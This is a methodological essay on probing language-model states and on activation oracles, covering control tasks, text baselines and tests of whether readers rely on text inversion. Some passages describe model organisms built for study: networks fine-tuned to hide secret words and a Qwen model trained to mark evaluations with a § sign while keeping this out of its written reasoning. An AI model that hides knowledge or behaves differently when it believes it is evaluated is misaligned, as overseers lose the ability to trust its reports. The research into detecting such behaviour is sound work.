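Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that experimenters should not restrict the probe. If probing is meant to estimate the mutual information between state and property, the most accurate probe gives the closest estimate. But as Braun notes in summarising this work, a sufficiently flexible probe can recover any property computable from the input. This approach therefore cannot distinguish a network that solves riddles from one that only stores them.

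Voita and Titov, also in 2020, proposed measuring how much effort it takes to extract the property. Their measure, *description length*, is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the states. Suppose a sender has the answers to 1,000 riddles and a receiver has only the states. If they don't use the states, each answer takes log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits, for a total of about 3,585 bits.

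To save bits, both sides train the same probe on the answers sent so far. Sending the next correct answer then takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gives it. If a probe gives all possible answers equal probability for the first 100 riddles and then gives every correct answer a probability of 0.9, sending all the answers takes about 495 bits. If the probe needs 800 riddles to reach the same level, the total is about 2,900 bits, although the final accuracy is the same.

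Description length penalises memorising without a separate control task. Random tags take many bits to send because the probe has to learn each word's tag individually. However, description length doesn't show whether the network contributed anything, since a probe may learn a surface cue such as the word *boats* as quickly as a feature that represents Venice.

### Control labels for a token's position

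Random labels for word types test one kind of memorising, and other experiments need labels tied to other regularities, such as position, which concerned Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had two language models answer questions both with step-by-step reasoning and directly. They then replaced the last state of the direct prompt with the state at each reasoning token in turn. They labelled the substituted state *recovering* if the model then answered correctly and *failed* if it didn't.

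A linear probe was trained to predict this label from the state. Earlier tokens in the reasoning are labelled as recovering more often than later ones, so the probe could score well just by detecting a token's position in the reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls.

- The *origin control* gives all states at the same position one random label. Every 17th token might be "recovering" and every 18th "failed". A probe can learn these labels only by identifying the position.
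- The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but which questions succeed there becomes random.

| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The figures are AUROCs averaged over 25 tasks. The origin control shows that the probes can read position from the states to some extent. The within-position control tests the rival explanation more directly, because it measures how well a probe can do by using the actual success rate at each position. Such a probe scores about 0.05 above chance, compared with about 0.3 above chance for the real labels, so position explains only a small part of the result.

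The averages hide a failure on one task, about causal judgements, where the Qwen probe scored 0.524, slightly below its origin control. Neither control accounts for differences between questions. The AUROC pools states from all the questions in a task, so, as in Bulut's analysis, a probe that only recognises easy questions could beat both controls.

### Probes on the embedding layer

Random labels show what a probe can memorise, but not whether the real labels can be predicted from the text. To test this, the experimenter trains the same kind of probe on a simpler representation of the text, most conveniently the network's own layer 0, which holds only the token embeddings.

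In the blog post *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) probed Gemma 3 1B, a small open model with 26 layers, for the sentiment of short sentences containing a positive or negative adjective. The probe read the model's states averaged across each sentence, and none of the test adjectives appeared in the probe's training sentences. It classified all 48 test sentences correctly at layer 0 and at almost every later layer.

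Keeping the test words out of training didn't prevent this, because *glorious* and *wonderful* have similar embeddings. So a perfect score at layer 12 isn't evidence that the network has computed anything about sentiment by that layer.

Selectivity did not reveal the problem either. It peaked at 0.73 at layer 3, which Leung takes as evidence that the signal is real. Since the probe's accuracy can't exceed 1, its accuracy on shuffled labels must have been 0.27 or lower, well under the 0.5 expected for two equally common answers. With so few test sentences, a single shuffle can give an unusual score, so averaging over many shuffles before subtracting is better.

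Leung then chose a label that depends on two words together. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" are positive, while "terrible" and "not wonderful" are negative, so neither the adjective nor the presence of *not* predicts the label by itself. On 64 test sentences, the probe scored 0.500 at layer 0, 0.73 at layer 4, 0.88 at layer 5 and 1.000 at layer 8.

A linear probe can score above 0.500 using the separate words alone. At layer 0, it adds up a contribution from each word, and *not* changes the total in the same direction whichever adjective follows. If *not* lowers the total, it can turn *wonderful* from positive to negative, but it can't turn *terrible* from negative to positive. The probe can therefore get at most three of the four combinations right, a score of 0.750. The scores for layers 1 to 4 are all below 0.750, so the evidence that the network has combined the words is clear only from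 layer 5 onwards.

Even then, the curve shows only the point at which a linear probe can read the combined sentiment. Leung points out that finding the components that combine the words would require an intervention.

### An exact ceiling for readers that ignore order

In an artificial task, an experimenter can sometimes calculate the best score that any text reader in a given class could reach. One informal experiment gave Qwen2.5-1.5B about 4,000 invented records of login sessions. In these sessions, three failed attempts lock the account, logging out resets the count, and writing is allowed only after logging in. The records list the events but not which of six conditions the session is in, such as "logged in", "locked" or "two failures".

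A linear probe identified the condition from the network's state 88.6 per cent of the time. Always guessing the most common condition gives 20 per cent, and a classifier trained on the text alone reached 76.9 per cent.

Some sets of events lead to different conditions depending on their order. For example, a login followed by a logout ends differently from a logout followed by a login. A classifier that ignores order can do no better than predict the most common condition among all points in the records with the same event counts. The chance-level formula, with the event counts as *v*, gives its maximum accuracy. At the points where order matters, this maximum is 60.4 per cent. The probe scored 80.8 per cent there, and a word-count classifier scored 53 per cent.

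Unlike the score of a trained text baseline, this ceiling applies to every reader that ignores order. It doesn't apply to a reader that uses mainly the last few events, so beating it doesn't show that the network follows the whole session. When the only choices were "two failures" and "locked", which differ only in the number of failed attempts, the probe was right 50.8 per cent of the time. The probe could read some effects of order but not this count.

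The same experiment used random labels to choose a layer. The probe did well at early layers on labels that depended only on a record's phrasing, which suggested that it was memorising templates there. The later analysis therefore used layer 18, although accuracy on the real labels was highest at layer 4.

### Strong surface classifiers and their size

Ordinary text has no such exact ceiling, so the experimenter has to build a strong baseline. Braun did this for probes meant to detect whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. The probe learns to separate the suspect texts from reference texts that the model has not seen. It can succeed by detecting familiarity or any other difference between the two sets.

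Braun's baseline gives the same kind of probe, with the same folds, four sets of features:

- the average of the layer-0 embeddings
- the frequencies of character sequences three to five characters long
- surface measures such as length, punctuation and the share of digits
- the probabilities that an independent language model assigns to the text

On WikiMIA, a popular test set for this purpose, the baseline separated texts that models were trained on from texts they weren't with a balanced accuracy of about 0.86. The texts used in training are older, so the two sets differ in topic and vocabulary. On two pairs of sets drawn from a single source, the baseline scored between 0.490 and 0.521. An earlier probe of network states shows a similar pattern. Braun cites an AUC of 0.698 for it on WikiMIA, but 0.540 and 0.519 on models that had deliberately been given test questions once or twice, where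 the two sets did not differ by date. So few repetitions may leave little trace in a model, but the WikiMIA figure is not evidence that the probe detects such traces.

Braun found that subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can produce false positives when the baseline has many features. He simulated data in which the states contained nothing beyond surface differences, and tested whether the probe's best layer beat the baseline.

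| Features in the baseline | Baseline accuracy | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.652 | 3.0% |
| 400 | 0.609 | 53.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.570 | 98.8% |

The underlying difference between the sets was equally large in all three cases. Adding features without adding texts made that difference harder to learn, so the baseline's accuracy fell and the probe's advantage grew. A strong baseline is therefore one that scores well on held-out data, which may not be the one with the most features. Fitting several baselines and comparing the probe with the best of them, as Kazei did, avoids part of this problem.

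Braun's own solution is to compare layers. He multiplies the probe's accuracy at each layer by a weight and adds up the results. The weights sum to zero, so a baseline that is the same at every layer cancels out, whatever its size. This works only if surface cues are equally easy to read at every layer, which they are not. In one Pythia model, the accuracy due to surface differences varied by 29 points between layers.

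Braun therefore estimates this variation by training probes to separate two halves of the reference set, and subtracts it. The estimate is noisy. In tests on a model whose training data included benchmark questions, one result had a *p*-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 when he included the uncertainty in the correction. He reports no detection. Anyone who subtracts a baseline should likewise include its sampling error in the uncertainty of the result.

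### Measuring what the state adds to the text

Subtracting one score from another also gives only the net gain, since the probe and the baseline may be right about different riddles. The alternative is to train one probe on the text features alone and another on the text features together with the state. Hewitt and others called this approach *conditional probing* in 2021. Writing *B* for the baseline features, *S* for the state and *Y* for the answer, the state's contribution is

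gain = H(*Y* | *B*) − H(*Y* | *B*, *S*)

Here H is the lowest average value of −log₂ *p* that the chosen kind of probe can reach, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct answer. The kind of probe has to be restricted. If any probe were allowed and *B* contained the whole riddle, the gain would always be zero, because the state is computed from the text. When the probe is linear and *B* contains the layer-0 embeddings, a positive gain means the network has made some information about the answer easier to read than it was in the separate words.

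In theory the gain can't be negative, because the larger probe could give the state zero weight. In practice the larger probe has more weights to fit on the same data and may do worse, for the reason Braun's simulations illustrate. The experimenter can make the comparison fairer by adding as many random numbers to the baseline probe's input as there are numbers in the state.

### Untrained networks and random features

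Even a network with random weights produces states that depend on its input. A probe can often recover words from these states, and sometimes neighbouring words too, because the architecture mixes positions. A probe's score on an untrained network measures how much of the result needs only the text, the architecture and the probe.

Alongside their control task, Hewitt and Liang used a baseline that passed ELMo's learned word embeddings through untrained recurrent layers. The table gives the results for a linear probe, in per cent.

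| Source of the states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Hewitt and Liang argue that the probe on layer 2 must rely more on something the network has learned. The random tags show that words are harder to identify at that layer, yet the probe still scores 96.6 per cent on the real tags. Subtracting the untrained baseline would instead suggest that training added almost nothing, since layer 2 is only 0.3 points better than the untrained layers on the real tags.

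Their explanation is plausible, but layer 2 might instead blur the differences between individual nouns while preserving what their embeddings have in common. The probe could then still predict the real tags but no longer the random ones, even if the layer had encoded nothing from context. A conditional probe with the word embeddings as its baseline would better separate these explanations.

The result also depends on which parts of the network the experimenter resets. When Li and colleagues reset every weight in GPT-2, including the word embeddings, their linear probe's accuracy on real tags was 38.84 per cent. The learned embeddings probably explain much of the gap between this and 96.3 per cent, though the two studies also differ in network, data and training time. The trained network's margin over the baseline includes the information about individual words held in its embeddings only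 if the baseline resets them too.

A probe's score on an untrained network can also have nothing to do with the network's states. Li and colleagues probed GPT-2 for whether two phrases refer to the same thing. On the untrained network, all three probes scored 78.33 per cent, exactly the score for always giving the more common answer. On the trained network, the linear probe scored 81.21 per cent, which is far above the nominal chance level of 50 per cent but less than three percentage points above that baseline.

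He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, combined several of these baselines to study when a language model acquires an ability. They probed the Pythia models at 32 points in training for whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, which determines the verb form. For example, "The keys to the cabinet" should be followed by *are*. By step 512, about 0.4 per cent of the way through training, a probe on the largest model was close to perfect, but the model's own output was still at chance between the singular and plural verb.

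They compared their probes with probes on three other inputs:

- The states of the same network at step 0 show what a probe can read before training.
- Indicators of which tokens the prompt contains show whether surface words are enough.
- Random Gaussian numbers, as many as in the real states, show whether the classifier can succeed with unrelated features.

The token and Gaussian probes stayed near chance. He and colleagues found the same early gap in every other verb-agreement test where the probe itself started near chance.

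A score near chance means something different for each of these inputs. The Gaussian numbers are unrelated to the labels, so their expected score is chance whatever the network does. Like the layer-0 reading that Ben-Ami and colleagues criticised, they can expose a faulty split but provide no evidence about the network. The token probe was at a disadvantage because the folds kept all prompts with the same subject noun together, so it could not have learned that *keys* is plural if *keys* occurred only in the test data.

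Another possible explanation is that by step 512 the network has learned similar embeddings for plural nouns, as Gemma has for positive adjectives, and attention copies this information to the end of the prompt. The existing controls do not rule this out, because the step-0 network has no such embeddings and the token indicators do not reflect similarity between words. A probe on the average of the word embeddings at step 512 would test it. This explanation would not affect He and colleagues' main claim, that the state contains the information before the output expresses it, because copied information counts too. It would weaken the further conclusion that the network had already worked out which noun was the subject.

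### Rival explanations and their controls

| Rival explanation | Control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorises an answer for each word or clue | One random label per word type or clue | Whether the probe learns real regularities in the text |
| The data split or the code leaks the labels | Shuffled labels, or Gaussian features | What information the states contain |
| A token's position predicts its label | Real labels shuffled within each position | Differences between questions |
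| The words give away the answer | Surface classifier, or a probe on layer 0 | Cues that the baseline can't use, such as word order |
| The probe does well only where the text baseline already does | Conditional probing | Information that a stronger probe could get from the text |
| Any network with this architecture would give the same score | The same network with random weights | The contribution of learned word embeddings, if the reset includes them |

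## When the reader is itself a language model

Random labels measure what a probe learns from its training data, but not what a language model already knows, such as facts about Venice. Because a language model can write text, it can also practically use text inversion, reconstructing the input and answering from that. Both sources of answers come from how researchers build these readers.

### How oracles and autoencoders learn to answer

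An activation oracle begins as a copy of the network under study. Karvonen and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on top of the copy, using about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a system prompt that the oracle cannot see, such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
- yes-or-no questions about a text, adapted from seven classification datasets
- context prediction, in which the oracle receives the states of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write the tokens that came before or after them

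The oracle starts as a copy of the network, so it already has everything the network had learned about Venice. Its training also rewards text inversion, which is recovering the input text from the network's states. Context prediction rewards this directly, because the oracle has to produce earlier tokens from the states. The yes-or-no questions reward it indirectly, because an oracle that can recover a film review from the states can then classify the sentiment itself, and it gets the same training score as one that reads the network's own classification.

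A natural-language autoencoder, like the one in Dingeto's experiment, learns without questions or labels. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, set out the objective. If *z* is the state and *ẑ* is the vector that the reconstructor rebuilds from the verbaliser's description, reinforcement learning trains both models to maximise

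reward = −2(1 − cos(*z*, *ẑ*))

The reward is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, −2 when they are at right angles and −4 when they are opposite. Quoting the input would be a good strategy for the verbaliser, because the network computed the state from that input. If the verbaliser can recover only part of the text from the state, it can use world knowledge to guess the rest.

### A reader given only the text

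In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (a revised version of the 2025 preprint cited earlier), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested how much such readers depend on the states. They used six sets of questions from earlier work. In one set, the network reads a fragment that mentions New Zealand's fifty-cent coin, and the reader has to name the official currency.

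The experiment compared two readers, each a copy of the network. One was trained to answer questions about states and received the states of all tokens at one layer. The other had no extra training and received only the last token's state. As a control, the same model received the fragment itself, with no states. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Reader | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
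|---|---|---|
| Trained, all states at one layer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Untrained, last state only | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The text-only reader did as well as the trained one or better, even though the scoring put it at a disadvantage. An answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, and a chat model given ordinary text often takes longer to answer. The trained reader led on some tasks. With Llama, it named an athlete's sport 84 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the text-only reader, but with Ministral the text-only reader led by 83 per cent to 78.

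Li and colleagues then checked whether the states preserve enough of the text for inversion. They trained a separate copy of Llama to reconstruct passages from the states at layer 15 and tested it on the question fragments, which it had not seen. Given the states of all tokens, it reconstructed the fragments almost word for word, with a BLEU score of 95 out of 100. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share. With only the last state, the best score was 13. Those reconstructions had a similar sentence structure but the wrong names, so that "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

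An ordinary Llama model that answered from the full reconstructions averaged 0.64 over the six tasks. The trained reader, using states from the same layer, averaged 0.61. Text inversion could therefore explain the trained reader's overall score, though this does not prove the reader works that way.

### Facts that only the network has learned

To separate the reader's knowledge from the network's, Li and colleagues needed facts that only the network had learned. They invented 72 people, gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game, and fine-tuned networks on 500 texts about each person. They then took the states for a prompt such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and asked the reader for one of the facts. This dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions:

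- In the original version, the facts suit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the same facts are dealt out at random. Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, everything is invented. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

In the original version, the trained reader named the right country 72 per cent of the time, and the text-only reader did so 36 per cent of the time. In the shuffled version, they scored 3 and 2 per cent. In the fantasy version, both scored zero on every question, although the network itself could complete 86 per cent of the countries when prompted directly. An experimenter who ran only the original version could easily credit the gap to the network's states.

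A score of 3 per cent could mean that the reader got nothing from the states. To check this, Li and colleagues scored its answers about the shuffled network against the original labels.

| Facts the network learned | Labels used for scoring | Country | Music | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled | Original | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

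In the original version, the network's training and ordinary associations with the name both lead to Pakistan, so a correct answer could come from either source. After shuffling, a reader that reports what the network learned should answer France, while one that recovers the name and guesses from it should still answer Pakistan. For 94 per cent of the countries, the reader gave the answer that matched the name.

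Li and colleagues compare the shuffling to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, but a high score means opposite things in the two tests. A probe that does well on a control task has memorised the random labels it was trained on. In PersonaQA, only the network has learned the random facts, so a high score would be good evidence that the reader's answers come from the network.

The swapped labels show that the reader did not report what the network had been taught, but "Pakistan" could have come from either the reader's own knowledge or the network's state. The network began as the same Llama model as the reader and probably associated the name with Pakistan before its fine-tuning. If that association was still in the state, the reader may have reported it accurately. The new fact may also have been missing from the state, because the prompt contains only a name and the network may not retrieve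 a country until it is asked for one. In a related test with invented people, a linear probe trained on the states averaged only 25 per cent.

In a reverse experiment, Li and colleagues taught invented facts to the reader but not to the network, so the network could not have supplied the answers. The trained reader still gave the "right" answer 27 per cent of the time, averaged over the six attributes, whether by remembering or guessing. When both models had learned such facts, the reader averaged 24 per cent on people held out from its own training. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so a reader that had learned the list would score at least 10 per cent with the best constant guess. Li and colleagues' argument that a faithful reader should score zero if the network knows nothing is therefore too strict.

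The untrained reader scored higher on the shuffled facts, with 24 per cent for sports and 27 per cent for board games, but it had 32 attempts at each question, one for each layer into which the experimenters inserted the state. A single correct attempt was enough. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the score would be 1 − 0.99³², or 27.5 per cent. A text-only model sampled 32 times scored 19 per cent on both attributes.

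Karvonen and colleagues got a more favourable result with their own shuffled version of PersonaQA, which had 100 people. Their oracles averaged about 14 per cent on three open models, compared with about 5 per cent for an untrained copy reading the same states. World knowledge should not help with shuffled facts, so the oracles probably extracted something the networks had learned. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent, but the training mixtures made no clear difference for that model.

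### Questions that the text should not answer

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to design questions that a reader could not answer by text inversion. For training, they had a language model split a network's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the network's states on that part.

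They also built AObench, a set of eleven tests. In one, the oracle must predict whether a network is about to revise its reasoning, and in another, which answer the network would give if interrupted. The oracle's chance-adjusted score rose from 0.244 to 0.435 with the new training questions, states from several layers and other changes. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310.

One test gives the oracle the network's states for identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that only inverts the states to recover those tokens will fail. However, attention copies information from earlier text into later states, so an oracle could still pass by reconstructing part of that earlier text, without reading anything the network had inferred.

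A stricter control gives the network under study the full text and asks it the same question as the oracle. Asked why a network was about to revise its reasoning, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last state and 2.10 from the last 50. The network with the full text scored about as well as the oracle did with 20 states. This favours the oracle at 50 states, but more states also make inversion easier, as the BLEU scores of 13 and 95 suggest.

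In an early run, Bauer and colleagues also trained a model on the same tasks with the preceding text in place of the states. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they do not regard this as strong evidence. Even a well-established tie would be ambiguous, because the text-only model is a copy of the network and can compute the same states from the same text. A tie would mean that an oracle adds little for someone who already has the text, but it would not show that the states lack the information.

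AObench also showed that the oracles built on Qwen tended to answer "No" whatever the question, a bias that hides information. On a test for flattery in a network's reasoning, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but ranking the cases by how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" gave an AUC of 0.83.

To reduce invented answers, Bauer and colleagues suggest sampling ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight samples agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent but kept only 19.4 per cent of the items. However, agreement does not show where an answer came from, since a reader that associates Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan could give that answer in all ten samples.

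### Oracles that fail to report what is present

A reader can report too much, but it can also learn to leave something out, as Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, each to hint at one of five secret words, such as *leaf* or *moon*, without saying it. They then trained an oracle on each copy's states, expecting it to specialize in that copy's secret.

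The opposite happened. The table gives results for the networks trained only on the hinting game.

| Oracle's training states came from | Exact word recovered | Exact word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original network | 94% | 99% |
| A network with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A network with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

The blind spot is tied to the secret word the oracle was trained on rather than to the network it reads. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained one network to hide both *leaf* and *moon*, the oracle trained on *leaf* gave *leaf* a low probability and *moon* a much higher one, and the *moon* oracle did the reverse. One plausible reason is that the secret was present in all of the oracle's training states. A feature that never changes cannot help distinguish training questions, so the oracle could learn to ignore it without doing worse in training.

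The information still reached the oracle. A linear probe on the oracle's own late states could identify the secret word far above chance. More convincingly, removing the fine-tuned oracle's added weights from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability it gave to the word. The loss therefore occurred between receiving the information and putting it into words. Every oracle did worse on networks trained to refuse all requests for the secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

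If an oracle scores 1/12 on the riddles, the states may still contain a city. The same oracle may report *moon* and miss *leaf*, so the experimenter needs a positive control that tests this oracle on cities the network is known to be representing.

### Controls for language-model readers

Several controls keep the same reader and change its input. The next table gives the number of correct answers out of twelve for three imaginary readers. Each has a fixed question, a fixed list and no sampling. The first finds the city in the state, the second recovers the riddle and solves it, and the third always outputs "Paris".

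| What the reader receives | Finds the city | Solves the riddle | Always says "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The riddle's own state | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| No state | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The pre-input state | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Another riddle's state, never its own | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The riddle as text | Depends on its skill | 12 | 1 |

Only the text control can separate the first two readers, and only if the first is bad at riddles. The other controls catch different faults. With no state, the oracle answers from empty placeholders, which it never saw in training, so its guesses may differ from those it makes from a real state. The pre-input state avoids this problem because it is a real state from the same network. Another riddle's state is closer still to the normal input. A reader that uses this state should name the other riddle's city, so the experimenter should count those answers as well as those that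 name the original city. If the reader keeps naming the original city, its prompt is probably leaking the answer.

The unadapted base model can be used as a reader of either the states or the text. When it is given the states, the difference between its score and the oracle's measures what the oracle's training added, as in the comparison of 14 with 5 per cent, though some of that gain may be skill at answering in the right format. When it is given the text instead, its score measures how much of the oracle's score can be achieved without the states.

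When the reader has to choose between two answers, the experimenter should present them in both orders. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, where an oracle had to say whether a network believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment". If *s* is the oracle's preference for "evaluation" and *b* is its preference for whichever option comes first, the measured preference for "evaluation" is *s* + *b* when that option comes first and *s* − *b* when it comes second, so the average is *s*. Any constant bias toward the word "evaluation" remains in *s*. This bias can distort accuracy but not AUC, because it adds the same amount to every case.

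Donnelly and colleagues had trained the network, a version of Qwen3.5-27B, to put the sign § in its answer when it recognised an evaluation, and to leave any mention of this out of its written reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign gives a label for each prompt. The sign appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, but in 5.0 per cent on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Telling the network that it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3 per cent.

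Swapping the options does not stop an oracle from guessing based on content. An oracle that recovers a multiple-choice question can itself infer that the prompt is a test. In an equal mix of MMLU and HarmBench, a score that identified only the dataset would have an AUC of about 0.97, so the experimenter should compare prompts within a dataset.

Ten linear probes, 22 readings with the Jacobian lens and the oracles all failed to recover the label reliably from states before the § sign. Donnelly and colleagues had built these readers on the original network so that none could have learned what the sign meant. Since a reader can miss information that is present, the failure is stronger evidence about current readers than about the states.

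### When the answer comes from training

The pre-input control needs a different design when the answer is in the network's weights instead of its prompt. Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied networks fine-tuned to hide a secret word, with twenty words for each of four original models. They subtracted the original network's state from the fine-tuned network's state at the same position in the same prompt, and gave the difference to a verbaliser. The verbaliser's descriptions contained the secret word for most of the networks.

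The most informative positions came before the user's prompt. States there cannot contain information about a riddle in the prompt, but they can reveal how fine-tuning changed the network. Using them as an empty control would therefore subtract the signal the experimenter wants to measure. The appropriate control is the original network's state at the same position, before the training that determines the answer.

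Text inversion is little help here, because the prefix is the same for all twenty networks and does not mention the word. The twenty words also form a balanced answer set, so a fixed description would score only 1/20 for each word it named.

### What a clean pre-input control says about the reader's prior

It is tempting to conclude from a clean pre-input control that the reader's world knowledge played no part in the main score. The control does measure which city the reader prefers when the state tells it nothing. But much of the reader's knowledge concerns what to conclude from a clue, and the control contains no clue. Bayes' rule separates the two:

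P(city | clue) ∝ P(city) · P(clue | city)

The pre-input control measures only the first factor. Suppose the reader assigns equal probability to all twelve cities, and gives boats a 60 per cent chance of appearing in a riddle about Venice and a 5 per cent chance in a riddle about any other city. If the state reveals only that the riddle mentioned boats, the probability of Venice rises from 8.3 per cent to 0.6/(0.6 + 11 × 0.05), or 52 per cent. This can happen even if the network never connected boats with Venice, and the control would still score exactly 1/12.

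In PersonaQA, a control reading taken before the name would not detect the associations that apparently produced 94 per cent of the answers once the name was in the state. At the word "is" in "My name is Mohammad Aziz", the state is the same for all 72 people, so a deterministic reader would give everyone the same country.

A better control gives the reader only part of the information that points to the answer. Blasi Núñez and colleagues did something similar with word analogies. To test "France is to Paris as Italy is to Rome", they added the states for *Paris* and *Italy*, subtracted the state for *France*, and checked whether the reader's description of the result named Rome. When they took the states at the words themselves, 80 to 87 per cent of descriptions named the target word across the four models. But the reader might name Rome just because the combined state includes the one for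 *Italy*. They therefore kept only the analogies where the state for the third word, here *Italy*, never produced the target by itself, and the rate was still 77 to 82 per cent.

This rules out a guess from *Italy* alone, but not one from *Italy* and *capital city* together. A verbaliser that detected both could supply Rome from its own knowledge of geography. That possibility matters more in the riddle experiment, where the question is whether the network or the verbaliser solved the riddle, than it does for Blasi Núñez and colleagues, who wanted to know whether descriptions follow arithmetic on states.

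Crossed riddles, such as the earlier pair about two sisters, help control for reliance on partial clues, because a reader that guesses from *boats* and *bridge* can get only one version right. But a reader that recovers the whole riddle in order can still solve both.

To exclude that route as well, the experimenter can use shuffled facts, as in PersonaQA. Two copies of the network each learn a different random pairing of twelve invented festivals with the twelve cities, chosen so that no festival has the same city in both copies. The prompt names a festival, and the reader, which has not been trained on either pairing, has to name the city. Recovering the text gives the reader only the festival's name, so its answers can follow the change from one copy to the other only if it uses what each copy has learned. Success would show that the reader can report a city the network has learned, though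 the network would have recalled that city from training instead of working it out from a riddle.

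## What remains open when the controls are clean

Suppose the riddle experiment passes every control so far. The reader correctly identifies seven of the twelve cities from the states after the riddles, but only one, the chance level, from the states before them. The later states therefore contain information that predicts the city, but it may not be the signal the experimenter has in mind, and the network may not use it. If the reader had also identified only one city from the later states, the experimenter would need to know whether the reader could have found the information at all.

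### The final answer and the next word

A network that reasons in writing often names several candidate answers before it settles on one. Just before it writes *Rome*, its state must contain whatever it needs to produce that word. If *Rome* is also the final answer, a probe trained to predict the final answer can succeed by detecting only the upcoming word, and its score doesn't distinguish this from detecting the final answer itself.

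Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated answer decodability from decision using DecisionDepth, a set of artificial reasoning problems. Each problem has *K* candidate answers, and each candidate appears once in the description, in the same role and in a random position, so the surface text doesn't mark the correct one.

The first probe reading came at the end of the prompt, before the model, Qwen3.5-4B, had written any reasoning. The probe predicted the final answer correctly 17.8 per cent of the time, against a chance level of 18.0. Unlike a pre-input control, this reading could have been above chance, because the state can carry information from the whole problem. The model went on to solve 98.7 per cent of the problems. The probe's accuracy was still at chance halfway through the reasoning, and also sixteen tokens before the conclusion first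 stated the answer. It rose to 39.3 per cent four tokens before that point and 85.7 per cent one token before. An experimenter who read only the last of these states could easily report that the probe had found the model's decision.

Han and colleagues then looked at correct solutions whose reasoning names a wrong candidate before the right one. They took the state just before the first mention of a wrong candidate and trained two probes of the same kind on it, one to predict the candidate about to be named and one to predict the final answer.

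The two targets have different chance levels. The final answer can be any of the *K* candidates, so its chance level is 1/*K*. The next mention is never the final answer, so a reader that knew only the final answer could rule out one candidate and score 1/(*K* − 1). Han and colleagues therefore used this higher figure for the next mention. With five candidates, the chance level is 20 per cent for the final answer and 25 per cent for the next mention.

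| Model | Readings | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 353 | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 308 | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

To compare the targets, they subtracted one margin over chance from the other:

gap = [accuracy on next mention − 1/(*K* − 1)] − [accuracy on final answer − 1/*K*]

Averaged over the problems, the gap was 0.696 for Qwen and 0.575 for Llama. These readings came from layer 32, Qwen's last layer, which is used to predict the next token. The gap was already present at layer 20, where the figures were 90.6 per cent for the next mention and 21.2 per cent for the final answer, so it was not peculiar to the last layer.

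The states may still contain a little information about the final answer. Qwen's 22.1 per cent is 1.70 standard errors above chance, which is below the threshold of 3 that Han and colleagues had set but would be significant in an ordinary one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. In a larger set of 883 readings, some taken after the right answer had been named, the margin over chance was 4.5 points and passed the threshold.

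### A case that points the other way

A later experiment gave the opposite order. Han and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-8B, think at length about multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Their probes could use all the states up to the current position, and they scored them wherever the next option letter mentioned differed from the model's final answer. The baseline for each probe was to always guess the most common letter. At layer 22, the probe for the next letter beat its baseline by 23.0 points, and the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 points.

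The second probe seems to follow the model's choice rather than the correct answer. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8 per cent of the time and the correct one 11.5 per cent. It also beat its baseline by 40.2 points at positions before any letter had appeared in the reasoning, so it was not just copying recent text.

The size of the difference between the two probes is less informative than its direction, because the final answer stays the same throughout a solution while the next letter mentioned keeps changing. Even always guessing the best single letter for each question would get only 57.7 per cent of the next mentions right.

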